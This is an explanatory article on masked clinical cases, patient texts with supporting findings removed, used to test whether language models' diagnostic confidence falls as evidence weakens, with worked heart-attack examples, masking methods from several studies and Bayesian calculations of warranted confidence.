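# Clinical cases with masked evidence as a test of a model's diagnostic confidence

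## What a masked case is and what it tests

A masked case is a written patient case in which a researcher has removed, replaced or made vaguer one or more of the findings that support the diagnosis. Researchers give such cases to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, and check whether a model's confidence in its diagnosis drops. The patient's disease is the same after the edit, but the case contains weaker evidence for it. If the model's confidence stays high anyway, it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order another test.

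### How a diagnosis rests on findings

Clinicians seldom observe a disease directly. They work from findings: symptoms, signs on examination, test results and the patient's history. A text's diagnostic evidence is the findings in it that bear on which disease the patient has. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe diagnosis as estimating probabilities from baseline information and revising them as test results arrive. A 20% probability of pneumonia can call for a very different decision than a 90% probability.

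Take an invented patient:

> A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with (a) two hours of central chest pain. (b) The ECG shows ST elevation. (c) Repeated blood tests show a rise and fall in troponin. (d) Angiography shows a blocked coronary artery.

The patient has an acute myocardial infarction, or heart attack, in which heart muscle cells die because too little blood reaches them. This is the diagnosis on record for the source patient, and it serves as the correct answer, or reference diagnosis, for every version of the case. The four findings support this diagnosis in different ways.

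- (a) Pain in the centre of the chest is a typical symptom of heart muscle that is short of blood. Lung clots, inflammation around the heart and acid reflux can also cause chest pain.
- (b) An ECG, or electrocardiogram, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The ST segment is the stretch of the trace between the contraction of the main pumping chambers and their recovery. When it sits too high over one region of the heart, the artery that feeds the region has usually closed.
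- (c) Troponin is a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle into the blood. A level that rises and falls points to recent injury, whereas a steady high level suggests a long-standing condition. Troponin does not show what caused the injury.
- (d) For angiography, a doctor injects dye into the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle, and takes X-ray pictures. Here the pictures show a fresh clot, the direct cause of the infarction.

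For many diseases, a professional body publishes diagnostic criteria, which are rules for when a clinician may make the diagnosis. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) set out the current criteria for heart attacks in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, on behalf of four cardiology societies. No single criterion is enough. When an infarction is spontaneous, as in this patient, the diagnosis is "likely" if troponin shows acute injury and the patient also has typical symptoms or certain new ECG changes. Acute injury means a rise or fall in troponin with at least one value above the 99th percentile for the patient's sex. The diagnosis is "confirmed" when imaging also shows an acute problem in a coronary artery, or new damage to the heart muscle in a pattern that fits a lack of blood. Findings (a) to (c) therefore make this patient's diagnosis "likely", and (d) makes it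 "confirmed".

### Confidence and calibration

A researcher can ask a model for a diagnosis and for the probability that the diagnosis is correct, which is the model's stated confidence. This estimate is hard to judge from one case, because a diagnosis given 70% confidence could be right or wrong even if 70% was a good estimate. Researchers can instead compare the model's confidence with its accuracy over many cases. The model is well calibrated if the two match, so that about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are right.

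A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. A diagnostician that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and had the best calibration.

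### What complete cases cannot show

Most medical test sets give a model one fixed text per question. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) points out that most also assume the correct answer is always among the options. In clinical practice, histories are often incomplete and signs ambiguous, and the safest response may be not to give a definite answer.

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 full cases, which are patient texts with nothing removed. It gives 90% confidence every time and is right in 90 cases, so it is perfectly calibrated. But we can't tell from this result whether its confidence depends on the findings or whether it would give 90% to any medical text. If a researcher then removes key findings and accuracy falls to 50 in 100, a model that follows the evidence lowers its confidence to about 50%, while one that still gives 90% is overconfident by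 40 points.

Adding masked cases to the test set and computing calibration over the whole pool does not fully solve the problem. In the same example, the model is right in 140 of the 200 full and masked cases, or 70%. If it gave 70% confidence in every case, it would again be perfectly calibrated over the pool, even though its confidence would be 20 points too low on full cases and 20 points too high on masked ones.

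Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove the general point. They split the average squared gap between a model's confidence and its chance of answering correctly into an error in the average confidence for each problem and an error in how confidence changes between versions of the same problem. If every full case in the example has a 90% chance of success and every masked case 50%, the error in the average is zero and the error in the changes is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Calibration does not limit the error in the changes, so a researcher has to compare versions of the same case to find it.

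Li and colleagues use the term "evidence sensitivity" to mean that when the evidence changes, a model's confidence should change as much as its chance of being right. One of their cases shows how badly a model can fail at this. A two-day-old boy has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells that move stool along. The researchers gave different parts of his record to Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, and sampled ten answers each time.

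| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of 10 | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 2 | 0.96 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 |

Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to answering now rather than seeking more information. The researchers read it from the model's output probabilities and did not ask the model for a number. Ten answers give only a rough success rate, and this is a single case chosen as an illustration. Still, anyone who had tested the model only on the complete record would have found nothing wrong, because there it was totally confident and all ten answers were correct.

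### The matched pair

A matched pair consists of a full case and a masked case made from the same patient text. Both have the same reference diagnosis, but the masked case has less evidence. If the edit changes nothing else, any difference in the model's confidence must come from the missing findings. If the cases described different patients, the difference could also arise because one disease is harder to recognise than the other.

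Removing (d) from the chest-pain patient gives this masked case:

> A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with two hours of central chest pain. The ECG shows ST elevation. Repeated blood tests show a rise and fall in troponin.

Under the criteria of Mills and colleagues, the infarction has gone from confirmed to likely. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar patient in intensive care, who has chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue but no definitive angiography. Such a patient may have an infarction or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden and often temporary weakening of the heart muscle that can follow severe stress and can also raise troponin. A fresh clot in a coronary artery is strong evidence for infarction, so without that finding Takotsubo becomes more plausible, and confidence in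 infarction should fall.

The model's confidence should probably not fall far. Chest pain with ST elevation often makes the diagnosis straightforward, and Mills and colleagues allow a final diagnosis without imaging where imaging is unavailable or inappropriate. A drop from 97% to 90% on this pair might be sensible, but a drop to 30% would be too large. If the researcher also removed (b) and (c), only the chest pain would remain, and 90% would be far too high. The standard in each case is the warranted confidence, which is the confidence that the text shown justifies. Removing evidence usually lowers it, but may hardly change it if the remaining findings already establish the diagnosis.

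Some studies ask for a sufficiency judgement instead of a percentage. This is a yes-or-no answer to whether the text contains enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. In the chest-pain example, a researcher who requires imaging to confirm the diagnosis would expect "yes" for the full case and "no" for the masked one.

### Missing information in practice

Clinicians often work without information they need. *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (Smith et al., 2005) describes a survey of 253 clinicians in 32 US primary care clinics about 1,614 visits in 2003. The clinicians reported that important information was missing in 13.6% of visits. Laboratory results were missing most often (6.1% of all visits), followed by letters and dictated notes (5.4%), radiology results (3.8%), and history and examination findings (3.7%).

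The clinicians thought that 44% of these gaps were at least somewhat likely to harm the patient, and that nearly 60% might lead to delays or extra services. Smith and colleagues call for research to validate these judgements. The rate of gaps may be different now, because clinicians with full electronic records reported them much less often (odds ratio 0.40).

According to eWeek, the survey behind the 13.6% figure counted only information that was known to exist and that staff had not found by the end of the visit. It therefore excluded tests that nobody had ordered, although a missing test can leave a diagnosis just as uncertain. Other kinds of gaps may be more common in some settings. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination.

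### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of work on whether medical models' confidence is reliable. Savage and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of measuring confidence in GPT and Llama models: asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it assigns to its own words, and checking how often its repeated answers agree. When asked for a number, the models tended to overstate how reliable their answers were.

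Griot and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that language models lack the metacognition (monitoring of one's own judgement) that medical reasoning requires. Nazzal (2026) summarises their evidence in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*: models that did well on standard medical questions still failed to notice when the correct option was missing, when a question had no answer, or when they lacked the knowledge to answer.

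Newer models do better on that test. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reused Griot's 1,373 questions and found that the small model gpt-4.1-nano recognised 19.1% of the missing answers, while gpt-5.5 recognised 67.8%. Across all questions, gpt-5.5 was right 84.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 91.2%. Griot's conclusion therefore looks too sweeping for recent models, although gpt-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the missing answers.

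Removing the correct option, however, is a different test from removing evidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also replaced the correct option with one saying that the information was insufficient, but they left the clinical text unchanged, so a doctor could still have named the right answer from the text alone. A masked case gives the reader less evidence for that answer.

Zhou and colleagues applied this kind of editing to real hospital notes in their work on ConfiDx, a set of models trained to recognise diagnostic uncertainty. Their main dataset contains 24,367 notes, about half of them with part of the diagnostic evidence masked, and medical experts reviewed the edited notes to check that the diagnosis still held. Zhou and colleagues define a diagnosis as uncertain when there is too little evidence to meet the diagnostic criteria. This definition gives every note a clear but coarse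 label. If the criteria require imaging, a patient with chest pain, ST elevation and a changing troponin who lacks only an angiogram gets the same label as a patient with nothing but chest pain, although a doctor would be far more confident in the first patient's diagnosis.

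## Marking the evidence and removing it

To make a masked case, a researcher takes a patient text, deletes the diagnosis and anything that reveals it, marks the findings that support the diagnosis, removes some of them, and labels what is left. The hardest part is deciding which findings count as support and which of those to remove. Some researchers have used published diagnostic criteria, clinicians' rankings, or the type of information to decide, and others have written artificial cases from a list of weighted findings.

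### Choosing cases and deleting the diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues built the main ConfiDx dataset from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from nearly 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital. They included only diseases of the heart, the liver and the hormonal system. They then dropped every disease that had no clear diagnostic criteria, had fewer than two rules in its criteria, or never appeared as the main diagnosis in their notes. Eighteen diseases remained. Twelve make up the main dataset, and the other six, which had few notes, form a separate test set of 409 notes.

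The two-rule minimum suits masking because a disease with only one rule would leave a researcher little room to remove part of the evidence and keep the rest. But the filter also excludes diseases that doctors diagnose mainly by judgement, and those may be the ones they are least certain about.

Other researchers start from published case reports, which doctors write to describe instructive patients. For *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) began with 10,000 reports from an open collection. Clinicians picked out 500 rare cases and then chose 40 of these for close study. They preferred patients with an unusual course, overlapping symptoms or disease in several organs, and reports detailed enough to mask at several levels. Ajmal M. and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to routine cases, which are often simpler.

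Zhou and colleagues next removed the current diagnosis, which a hospital note usually names, often several times. Where applicable, they also removed the medication and discharge details, because the treatment can reveal the diagnosis. If the note on the chest-pain patient ended with "The patient received a stent and went home on aspirin and clopidogrel", a reader could infer a blocked coronary artery without seeing the angiogram.

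Ajmal M. and colleagues removed only the name of the disease at this stage, so a description of the treatment could remain. They also tested models on the original narrative, which still included the name. That version is a poor baseline for a study of confidence because a model can copy the diagnosis from the text. A full case with only the name removed and all the findings kept is a fairer baseline.

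### Marking evidence with published criteria

Zhou and colleagues collected criteria from professional guidelines, such as those of the American Diabetes Association for type 1 diabetes. They then looked in each note for passages that matched a criterion. One criterion for diabetes concerns thirst, frequent urination and unexplained weight loss. A matching passage might describe ten months of frequent urination and a loss of 15 kg.

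Several language-model agents did most of this marking, each handling part of the job. Human annotators also marked a sample of the notes so that the researchers could measure how well the human and model markings agreed. The notes in the main dataset average 1,640 words but only 3.15 marked pieces of evidence, so the support for a diagnosis may be a few phrases in several pages of text.

A note counted as complete if it kept all its marked evidence, and masked notes counted as incomplete. The main dataset had 12,183 masked notes.

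In one labeled example from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, the patient has acute liver failure, in which the liver stops working within weeks in someone without long-standing liver disease. The marked evidence is brain swelling on a head scan, an INR of 1.6 (the blood clots too slowly) and symptoms that began less than seven weeks ago. The label is "insufficient information", and the reason given is a lack of evidence on "No prior history of cirrhosis". Without that line, the patient could instead have old cirrhosis, which is permanent scarring of the liver, that has suddenly worsened.

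A label like this is more useful than a yes or no because it shows which rule is unmet. A researcher can then check whether a model that classifies the evidence as insufficient has identified the right gap.

Zhou and colleagues do not state in the article how many findings they masked in each note, how they chose them, or whether they deleted or replaced the text. Each note has about three pieces of evidence, so it matters a great deal whether they masked one or two.

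The researchers also do not state whether the complete and incomplete notes are matched pairs. The notes appear not to be paired, because giving every complete note a masked twin would make the totals even, and the main dataset has 24,367 notes and the separate test set has 409. In both, the number of incomplete notes is half the total, rounded down, as one would expect if the researchers masked half of the notes and left the rest unchanged. The two halves would then describe different patients, and nobody could compare a model's confidence about the same patient before and after masking.

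These labels also depend on the edition of the criteria. For heart attacks, Zhou and colleagues used the fourth universal definition, from 2018, under which a rise and fall in troponin with typical symptoms is enough for the diagnosis. The chest-pain patient without the angiogram would therefore have complete evidence. Under the 2026 criteria of Mills and colleagues, the infarction is only "likely", so the label could differ.

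### Ranking the clues

Clinicians find some clues much more convincing than others, although diagnostic criteria present evidence as a checklist. For CLExEval, Ajmal M. and colleagues had clinicians identify the diagnosis in each of 40 cases and rank the clues that most strongly supported it or ruled out the main alternatives. The clinicians then wrote five versions of each case, 200 texts in all.

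| Version | What the clinicians changed |
|---|---|
| Original narrative | Nothing; the text still names the diagnosis |
| Level 0 | Removed the name of the diagnosis |
| Level 1 | Removed the strongest supporting clue |
| Level 2 | Removed the two strongest clues or made them vaguer |
| Level 3 | Removed or generalised major clues, such as age and sex, timing, and findings specific to the disease |

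At every level they kept the text grammatical and preserved the broad clinical situation.

The step from Level 0 to Level 1 should remove only the clue that clinicians judged most important, so its effect is easy to interpret. The step to Level 3 is harder to interpret because it changes several things at once, and these differ from case to case. If a model's confidence falls at Level 3, the researcher can't tell whether the cause was the missing timing, age or findings.

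A ranking also orders the clues without showing how strong each one is. One patient's strongest clue might be a biopsy that settles the diagnosis by itself, while another's might be one of five blood tests that all support the same diagnosis. Removing the strongest clue at Level 1 takes far more evidence from the first case than from the second. Researchers can average over cases at the same level, but the level doesn't stand for a fixed amount of evidence.

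### Masking by type of information

A simpler approach is to remove all the evidence of one kind. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedClarify*, while testing a system that asks patients follow-up questions. They took 469 diagnostic cases from three public datasets, including exam-style questions and the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quizzes. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted each case's contents into symptoms, social history, past medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. The researchers masked one category at a time and later all six together.

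This method needs no judgement about which finding matters, so it is easy to apply to hundreds of cases. It also resembles some real situations, since laboratory results often arrive together and a doctor may have to act before any of them are back.

The drawback is that a category can combine findings that matter to the diagnosis with findings that don't. In a longer version of the chest-pain case, masking the laboratory tests would remove the troponin result along with a normal kidney test that has little to do with the heart. A category may also be empty, in which case masking it changes nothing. Wong and colleagues note that many of their cases have no social history. If a researcher includes those cases in the average, social history will look less important than it is in the patients who have one.

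Removing a whole category of findings may also remove evidence against the reference diagnosis. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that a finding's role depends on the diagnosis. A rash can be good evidence for lupus, an immune disease that affects many organs, but not for a hernia. They classify each finding by whether it supports the diagnosis, supports a competing diagnosis, counts against the diagnosis, makes it more likely in advance (such as a risk factor), or is probably irrelevant. If a researcher removes a finding that supports a competing diagnosis, the model's confidence in the reference diagnosis should rise. Removing a category that mixes roles could therefore produce almost no overall change in confidence, even if the model weighs each finding properly.

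### Removing findings in every combination

Liao and colleagues split each case into separate findings and showed models every possible subset. They used eight findings for each of 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that lists each patient's findings in a structured form. Eight findings have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, one of which contains all eight, so each case had 255 masked versions, or 127,500 in total. For another 400 cases, taken from two sets of case reports, they used six findings each, which gave 63 masked versions per case.

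The method shows whether findings overlap. Suppose that the chest-pain patient's angiogram is hidden and the pain is always shown. A model gives these probabilities of a heart attack (the numbers are invented):

| Evidence shown | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Chest pain | 40% |
| Chest pain and ST elevation | 85% |
| Chest pain and troponin change | 80% |
| Chest pain, ST elevation and troponin change | 92% |

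Removing the troponin result from the last version lowers confidence by 7 points, and removing the ECG result lowers it by 12, but removing both lowers it by 52. Each finding can largely substitute for the other, so the model can seem to barely use either one unless both are removed.

Liao and colleagues measure this overlap with an interaction score. For a set of findings S, they compute

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

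where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of findings in each set, and v(T) measures how strongly the model prefers the diagnosis when it sees only T. For two findings, this is the value with both, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. In the example it comes to 92 − 85 − 80 + 40 = −33 points. The negative score means that the two findings together add less than the sum of their separate effects. Liao and colleagues calculate v from the gap between the model's score for the diagnosis and its score for the closest competitor, not from a stated percentage.

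The number of versions doubles with each finding, and twenty findings would need over a million, so the method can't cover a long note. For longer cases, Liao and colleagues audited only a selection of findings, balanced to include supporting findings, findings for a competing diagnosis, absent symptoms and findings of little relevance. When they changed the selection rule, the overall pattern of results stayed similar, but only about half of the strongest interactions were the same.

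### Building cases from weighted findings

Nazzal avoided the problem of editing real texts by writing new ones. His 45 short cases describe older patients whose thinking has declined because of either probable Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The two can look alike, since depression in old age can slow thinking and cause memory complaints.

Nazzal first made two banks of features, one for Alzheimer-type decline and one for depression. The Alzheimer-type features include gradual worsening over months or years, relatives' reports of decline, and poor recall that hints do not improve. The depression features include low mood, loss of pleasure, poor sleep and distress about memory problems. Each feature has a weight, which the model never sees. The sum of the weights places a case on one of five levels, from strong evidence for Alzheimer-type decline, through an undecided middle, to strong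 evidence for depression.

For instance, gradual worsening might count +2 towards Alzheimer-type decline, poor recall +3 and low mood −2, for a total of +3. Without the recall result, the total would be 0 and the case would be undecided. These weights are invented, since Nazzal does not give the real ones in his paper.

At each of the five levels, he wrote cases in three conditions: clear, conflicting and missing. A case in the missing condition lacks one or more useful elements, such as a relative's account, the course over time, cognitive test results or a structured assessment of mood. He wrote three cases for each combination of level and condition, 45 in all, and used three wordings of the question for each case, which gives 135 trials.

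Removing a finding from a real patient's note usually makes the note less complete and weakens the evidence for the diagnosis. This layout separates the two effects. A case in Nazzal's set can lack a cognitive test and still contain strong evidence for Alzheimer-type decline from other features, so he can test whether a model responds to the strength of the evidence, the gap in the record or both.

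A drawback is that the cases don't come from real patients. The correct answer comes from the same features and weights that define the evidence, so if a weight is clinically wrong, the answer key may be wrong too. The undecided cases have no correct diagnosis, so Nazzal checks whether the model asks for more information and lowers its confidence. He also describes three separate cases per condition and does not pair each clear case with a masked copy, so comparing conditions means comparing groups of similar texts.

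### Four ways to edit the text

Once researchers know which finding to remove, they must decide what, if anything, to put in its place. They can delete the passage without marking the gap, insert a placeholder, use vaguer wording, or state that the test was not done.

Take the chest-pain patient again, and suppose that clinicians rank the angiogram as the strongest clue, ST elevation second and the troponin change third. Level 1 edits only the angiogram, Level 2 also edits the ECG, and Level 3 edits all three. With silent deletion, the masked cases read:

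> Level 1: A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with two hours of central chest pain. The ECG shows ST elevation. Repeated blood tests show a rise and fall in troponin.
>
> Level 2: A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with two hours of central chest pain. Repeated blood tests show a rise and fall in troponin.
>
> Level 3: A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with two hours of central chest pain.

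The other three operations keep a sentence in each place. Every level includes the edits from the rows above it.

| Level | Placeholder | Vaguer wording | Statement that the test was not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angiography shows [MASKED]. | Angiography shows coronary artery disease. | The patient has not had angiography. |
| 2 | The ECG shows [MASKED]. | The ECG is abnormal. | The patient has not had an ECG. |
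| 3 | Repeated blood tests show [MASKED]. | Troponin is raised. | The patient has not had a troponin test. |

Silent deletion gives the most natural text, but it is ambiguous. A reader of Level 1 can't tell whether the patient had no angiogram, is waiting for one, or had a normal one that the doctor didn't mention. Deletion is also easy to misread when the deleted finding is negative. Liao and colleagues point out that removing "no chest pain" from a case makes the information unavailable, but doesn't mean that the patient has chest pain.

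With a placeholder, the reader learns that a doctor did the test and that someone has hidden the result. The fact that the test was done can be a clue, because doctors order angiography when they suspect a problem in the coronary arteries. A placeholder that covers the whole sentence reveals less, but the reader still knows that something is missing.

Vaguer wording weakens the evidence without removing it. "Troponin is raised" sounds close to the original, but it no longer shows a rise and fall, so the high level could be long-standing. The vaguer angiogram result doesn't establish a heart attack either, because many 62-year-olds have some coronary artery disease without having one. But the Level 3 patient in this column still has chest pain, an abnormal ECG, raised troponin and diseased coronary arteries, and most doctors would suspect a heart attack. With silent deletion, the Level 3 patient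 has only chest pain, which fits many diseases. For example, one of Wong and colleagues' patients is a 50-year-old man with an hour of severe pain in the lower chest, and his reference diagnosis is acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

Stating that the test was not done removes the ambiguity of deletion, but it is false for the source patient. It can also puzzle a doctor reading the case. Emergency departments record an ECG very early in patients with chest pain, so a troponin result with no ECG would seem odd. A reader might even take the missing test as a sign that the treating doctors suspected something else.

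Researchers can also put the warning in the instructions. When Liao and colleagues deleted findings, they stated in the prompt that some evidence from the original case was not shown, without identifying which evidence. In a second version, they wrote "not specified" beside each hidden field and told the model not to assume that the finding was present or absent. The change of wording altered the results of all five models they tested, so a study should report exactly which operation it used.

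### When ranking and criteria disagree

A clinician's ranking and a set of criteria can also lead to different labels. With silent deletion, the Level 2 patient has chest pain and a rise and fall in troponin. Under the criteria of Mills and colleagues, this is still a "likely" infarction, as at Level 1, although the case no longer includes a finding that doctors consider very strong.

Suppose the researcher removes the troponin result at Level 2 and keeps the ECG. The patient has chest pain and ST elevation but no longer meets the criteria for a likely infarction, because they depend on troponin. Yet many doctors would worry more about this patient than about the other one, and would arrange urgent treatment without waiting for a blood test.

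A researcher who uses criteria to label the cases should also use them to choose which evidence to remove. Otherwise, some cases will lose strong evidence but keep the same label, and a model that correctly becomes less confident will seem to have made a mistake.

### The procedure as an algorithm

The steps below produce matched pairs and combine practices from several of these studies. No single study follows all of them.

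1. Choose a patient text with a reference diagnosis D. If criteria will supply the labels, skip diseases with no clear criteria or with only one rule.
2. Delete the name of D and any treatment, discharge or outcome details that reveal it. Save the result as the full case.
3. List the findings that bear on D. For each one, note whether it supports D, supports a competitor or counts against D, and record every place where it appears.
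4. Select a set R of supporting findings to remove, by rule, rank, type or combination.
5. Choose one editing operation and apply it to every mention of every finding in R. Repair the grammar and change nothing else.
6. Compare the remaining findings with the criteria. Label the text sufficient or insufficient, and record any rule that is no longer met.
7. Have clinicians review the masked case, and correct or discard it if it fails.
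8. Save the masked case with its full case, D, R, the editing operation and the label.
9. To make another level, return to step 4 and add findings to R.

Step 3 takes the most care in a real hospital note, because a doctor may mention the troponin result in the history, the laboratory section and the summary, and deleting it in one place leaves it in the other two. Step 8 is easy but important, because without a record of R, nobody can later check whether a model's confidence fell more when a strong finding was removed than when a weak one was.

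### Control, realism and cost

Artificial cases give the researcher the most control. Nazzal put every feature into the texts himself, so he knows what each one contains, and he can add cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. But his set covers only one pair of diseases, and a model that does well on 45 tidy vignettes may do worse on a long note full of old illnesses and irrelevant tests.

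The hospital notes in ConfiDx contain that clutter, which makes them the most realistic of these texts. They are also the hardest to edit cleanly. Language-model agents made it practical to mark more than 24,000 of them, but an agent may miss a finding or mark the wrong passage. For a set of 20 published case reports, Zhou and colleagues had two experts read every report and mark all the evidence themselves.

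Having clinicians rank the evidence takes the most time per case. Ajmal M. and colleagues estimate that their dataset took about 1,000 hours of work by two doctors and two senior medical interns, or 25 hours for each of the 40 source cases. This includes scoring the models' answers as well as preparing the texts. The resulting dataset has five versions of each patient's case and an expert opinion on which clue matters most, neither of which the ConfiDx article describes.

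Once the findings are in separate fields, a program can mask them by type or in every combination with little effort. How realistic the masked cases are depends on their source. Exam questions usually contain few irrelevant details, so removing any one finding tends to matter more than it would in a hospital note. Some combinations are also unlikely in practice, such as a patient with a biopsy result and no recorded symptoms.

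A test of diagnostic confidence needs matched pairs of full and masked cases, so forty well-documented cases in several versions can be more useful than 24,000 unpaired notes, which mainly show how often a model recognises an incomplete record. A sensible compromise would be to use criteria to mark the evidence in a large set of hospital notes, keep the full version of each masked case, and ask clinicians to rank the findings in a small sample.

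## What stays the same after masking, and how confident one should then be

To judge a model's confidence in a masked case, a researcher needs to know whether the reference diagnosis is still the best answer and how much confidence the remaining text supports, neither of which is obvious from the masking alone.

### Three meanings of an unchanged diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues had experts check that masking "did not alter the diagnosis". That could mean any of the following:

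- The patient still has the same disease, which is true of every masked case.
- The same disease is still the most likely one, given the remaining text.
- The remaining text still justifies a firm diagnosis.

A masked case is a good test of confidence when masking weakens the grounds for a firm diagnosis but the same disease stays the most likely. If the grounds don't get weaker, the model's confidence shouldn't fall. If another disease becomes the most likely, a good model should switch to it, which makes its confidence before and after masking hard to compare. For example, if a model goes from 95% sure of a heart attack to 60% sure of acid reflux, the two figures refer to different diseases. The model would also lose marks for a sensible answer, because the reference diagnosis is still a heart attack.

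A researcher can partly avoid this problem by asking for the probability of a heart attack in both versions of the case. But this question mentions a diagnosis that a reader of the masked case might not have thought of.

Two of Zhou and colleagues' examples suit this test because masking leaves the most likely disease unchanged but the diagnosis is no longer firm. The liver patient's masked note still pointed mainly to acute liver failure, with old cirrhosis as a less likely alternative. The other example is a case report of primary biliary cholangitis, in which the immune system slowly destroys the small bile ducts. After masking, the report no longer met the criteria for that disease and could also have described autoimmune hepatitis, an immune attack on the liver cells, though this was less likely.

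### Calculating the warranted confidence

Bayes' rule shows how far confidence should fall. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each finding multiplies the odds of the disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

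odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the patients whom the emergency department assesses for a possible heart attack are having one, which gives starting odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratios are 2 for the chest pain, 10 for ST elevation on the ECG, 8 for the troponin change and 20 for the angiogram. With all four findings, the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 800, a probability of 800/801, or 99.9%. Masking a finding removes its factor from this product.

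| Findings in the text | Odds of infarction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, ECG, troponin, angiogram | 800 | 99.9% |
| Pain, ECG, angiogram | 100 | 99.0% |
| Pain, ECG, troponin | 40 | 97.6% |
| Pain, ECG | 5 | 83% |
| Pain, troponin | 4 | 80% |
| Pain | 0.5 | 33% |

Removing the troponin result lowers the probability of the diagnosis by less than one point in the full case, but by 14 points, from 97.6% to 83%, in the text that already lacks the angiogram. The result is equally strong evidence in both texts, and removing it divides the odds by 8 each time, but it is redundant in the full case because the other findings already make the diagnosis nearly certain.

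A model that gives 99% with and without the troponin result has not ignored the evidence, so a researcher who expects confidence to fall whenever a finding is removed would wrongly mark it down. Masked cases are more informative when the masking removes enough evidence to bring the probability well below 100%, as in the text with only pain and ECG.

A small change in probability can still matter to the patient if the treatment would be dangerous for someone with another disease. Without the troponin result, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong rises from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 100. A model that answers in whole percentages can barely express that difference.

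With pain alone, the probability of infarction is 33%, so infarction is now less likely than not. It could still be the most likely single disease if the other 67% is spread over many conditions, but not if acid reflux alone accounts for 40%. A researcher who wants the reference diagnosis to remain the most likely one would have to check this before using the pain-only text.

### The starting probability

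The more evidence a researcher removes, the more the answer depends on the probability before any findings. If the chest-pain patient came from a group in which only 2% have a heart attack, instead of 20%, the probability with all four findings would be 98.5%, barely lower than before. With only pain and ECG, it would fall from 83% to 29%. Two experts who agree about the full case could therefore disagree widely about the masked one without either misreading a finding.

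The setting is worth keeping in the text because readers can use a line like "A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department" to estimate roughly how common heart attacks are among such patients. Rates from one setting can be badly wrong in another. Of the 660 hospital patients whom Gao and colleagues studied, 43% had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which is far above the rate in any ordinary clinic.

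### Findings that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, and separately among patients without it, having one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. This is often false. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, can cause chest pain, ST elevation and raised troponin together. So among patients who are not having a heart attack, those with ST elevation are more likely to have raised troponin too, and the troponin result adds less once the reader has seen the ST elevation on the ECG.

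If the troponin result's likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2 for that reason, the probability given pain, ECG and troponin is 91% (odds of 10) rather than 97.6%. Removing the troponin result should then lower confidence by 8 percentage points rather than 14.

A simulation shows how large such effects can be. *SimSUM* (Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester, 2024) generated 10,000 artificial patients with respiratory complaints from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In this network, chest pain can come from pneumonia (probability 0.3), coughing (0.2) or an unlisted cause (0.05), and each cause acts independently. Among patients without a cold or chronic lung disease, one with both pneumonia and a cough has no pain only if all three causes fail to produce it. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.53, so 47% of such patients have pain. The figures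 for other patients are calculated the same way.

| | Pain with pneumonia | Pain without pneumonia | Likelihood ratio of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a cough | 47% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Patient has no cough | 34% | 5% | 6.7 |

Pain is much stronger evidence of pneumonia in a patient who isn't coughing, because coughing could also explain the pain. Removing the same sentence about pain should therefore lower confidence in pneumonia more when the patient has no cough, and a fixed weight for each finding can't capture that difference.

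### Criteria as the standard

Nobody has likelihood ratios for every combination of findings in real patients, so a researcher needs another standard for how confident the model should be. That standard could be whether the text meets diagnostic criteria, what a panel of clinicians estimates, the exact probability in a simulated world, or how often the model itself gets that version of the case right.

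Zhou and colleagues used criteria they describe as proxies for sufficient evidence. The researcher needs only a published rule and a text clear enough to apply it to, and two people who apply the rule should usually reach the same label. But the label records whether the documentation is complete, which can differ from whether the diagnosis is probable.

The heart attack criteria of Mills and colleagues show the conflict because they require a rise or fall in troponin even when a patient has ST elevation and a visible clot.

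| Findings in the text | Probability (invented figures) | Status under the 2026 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, ECG, angiogram | 99.0% | Not met |
| Pain, ECG, troponin | 97.6% | Likely |
| Pain, ECG | 83% | Not met |
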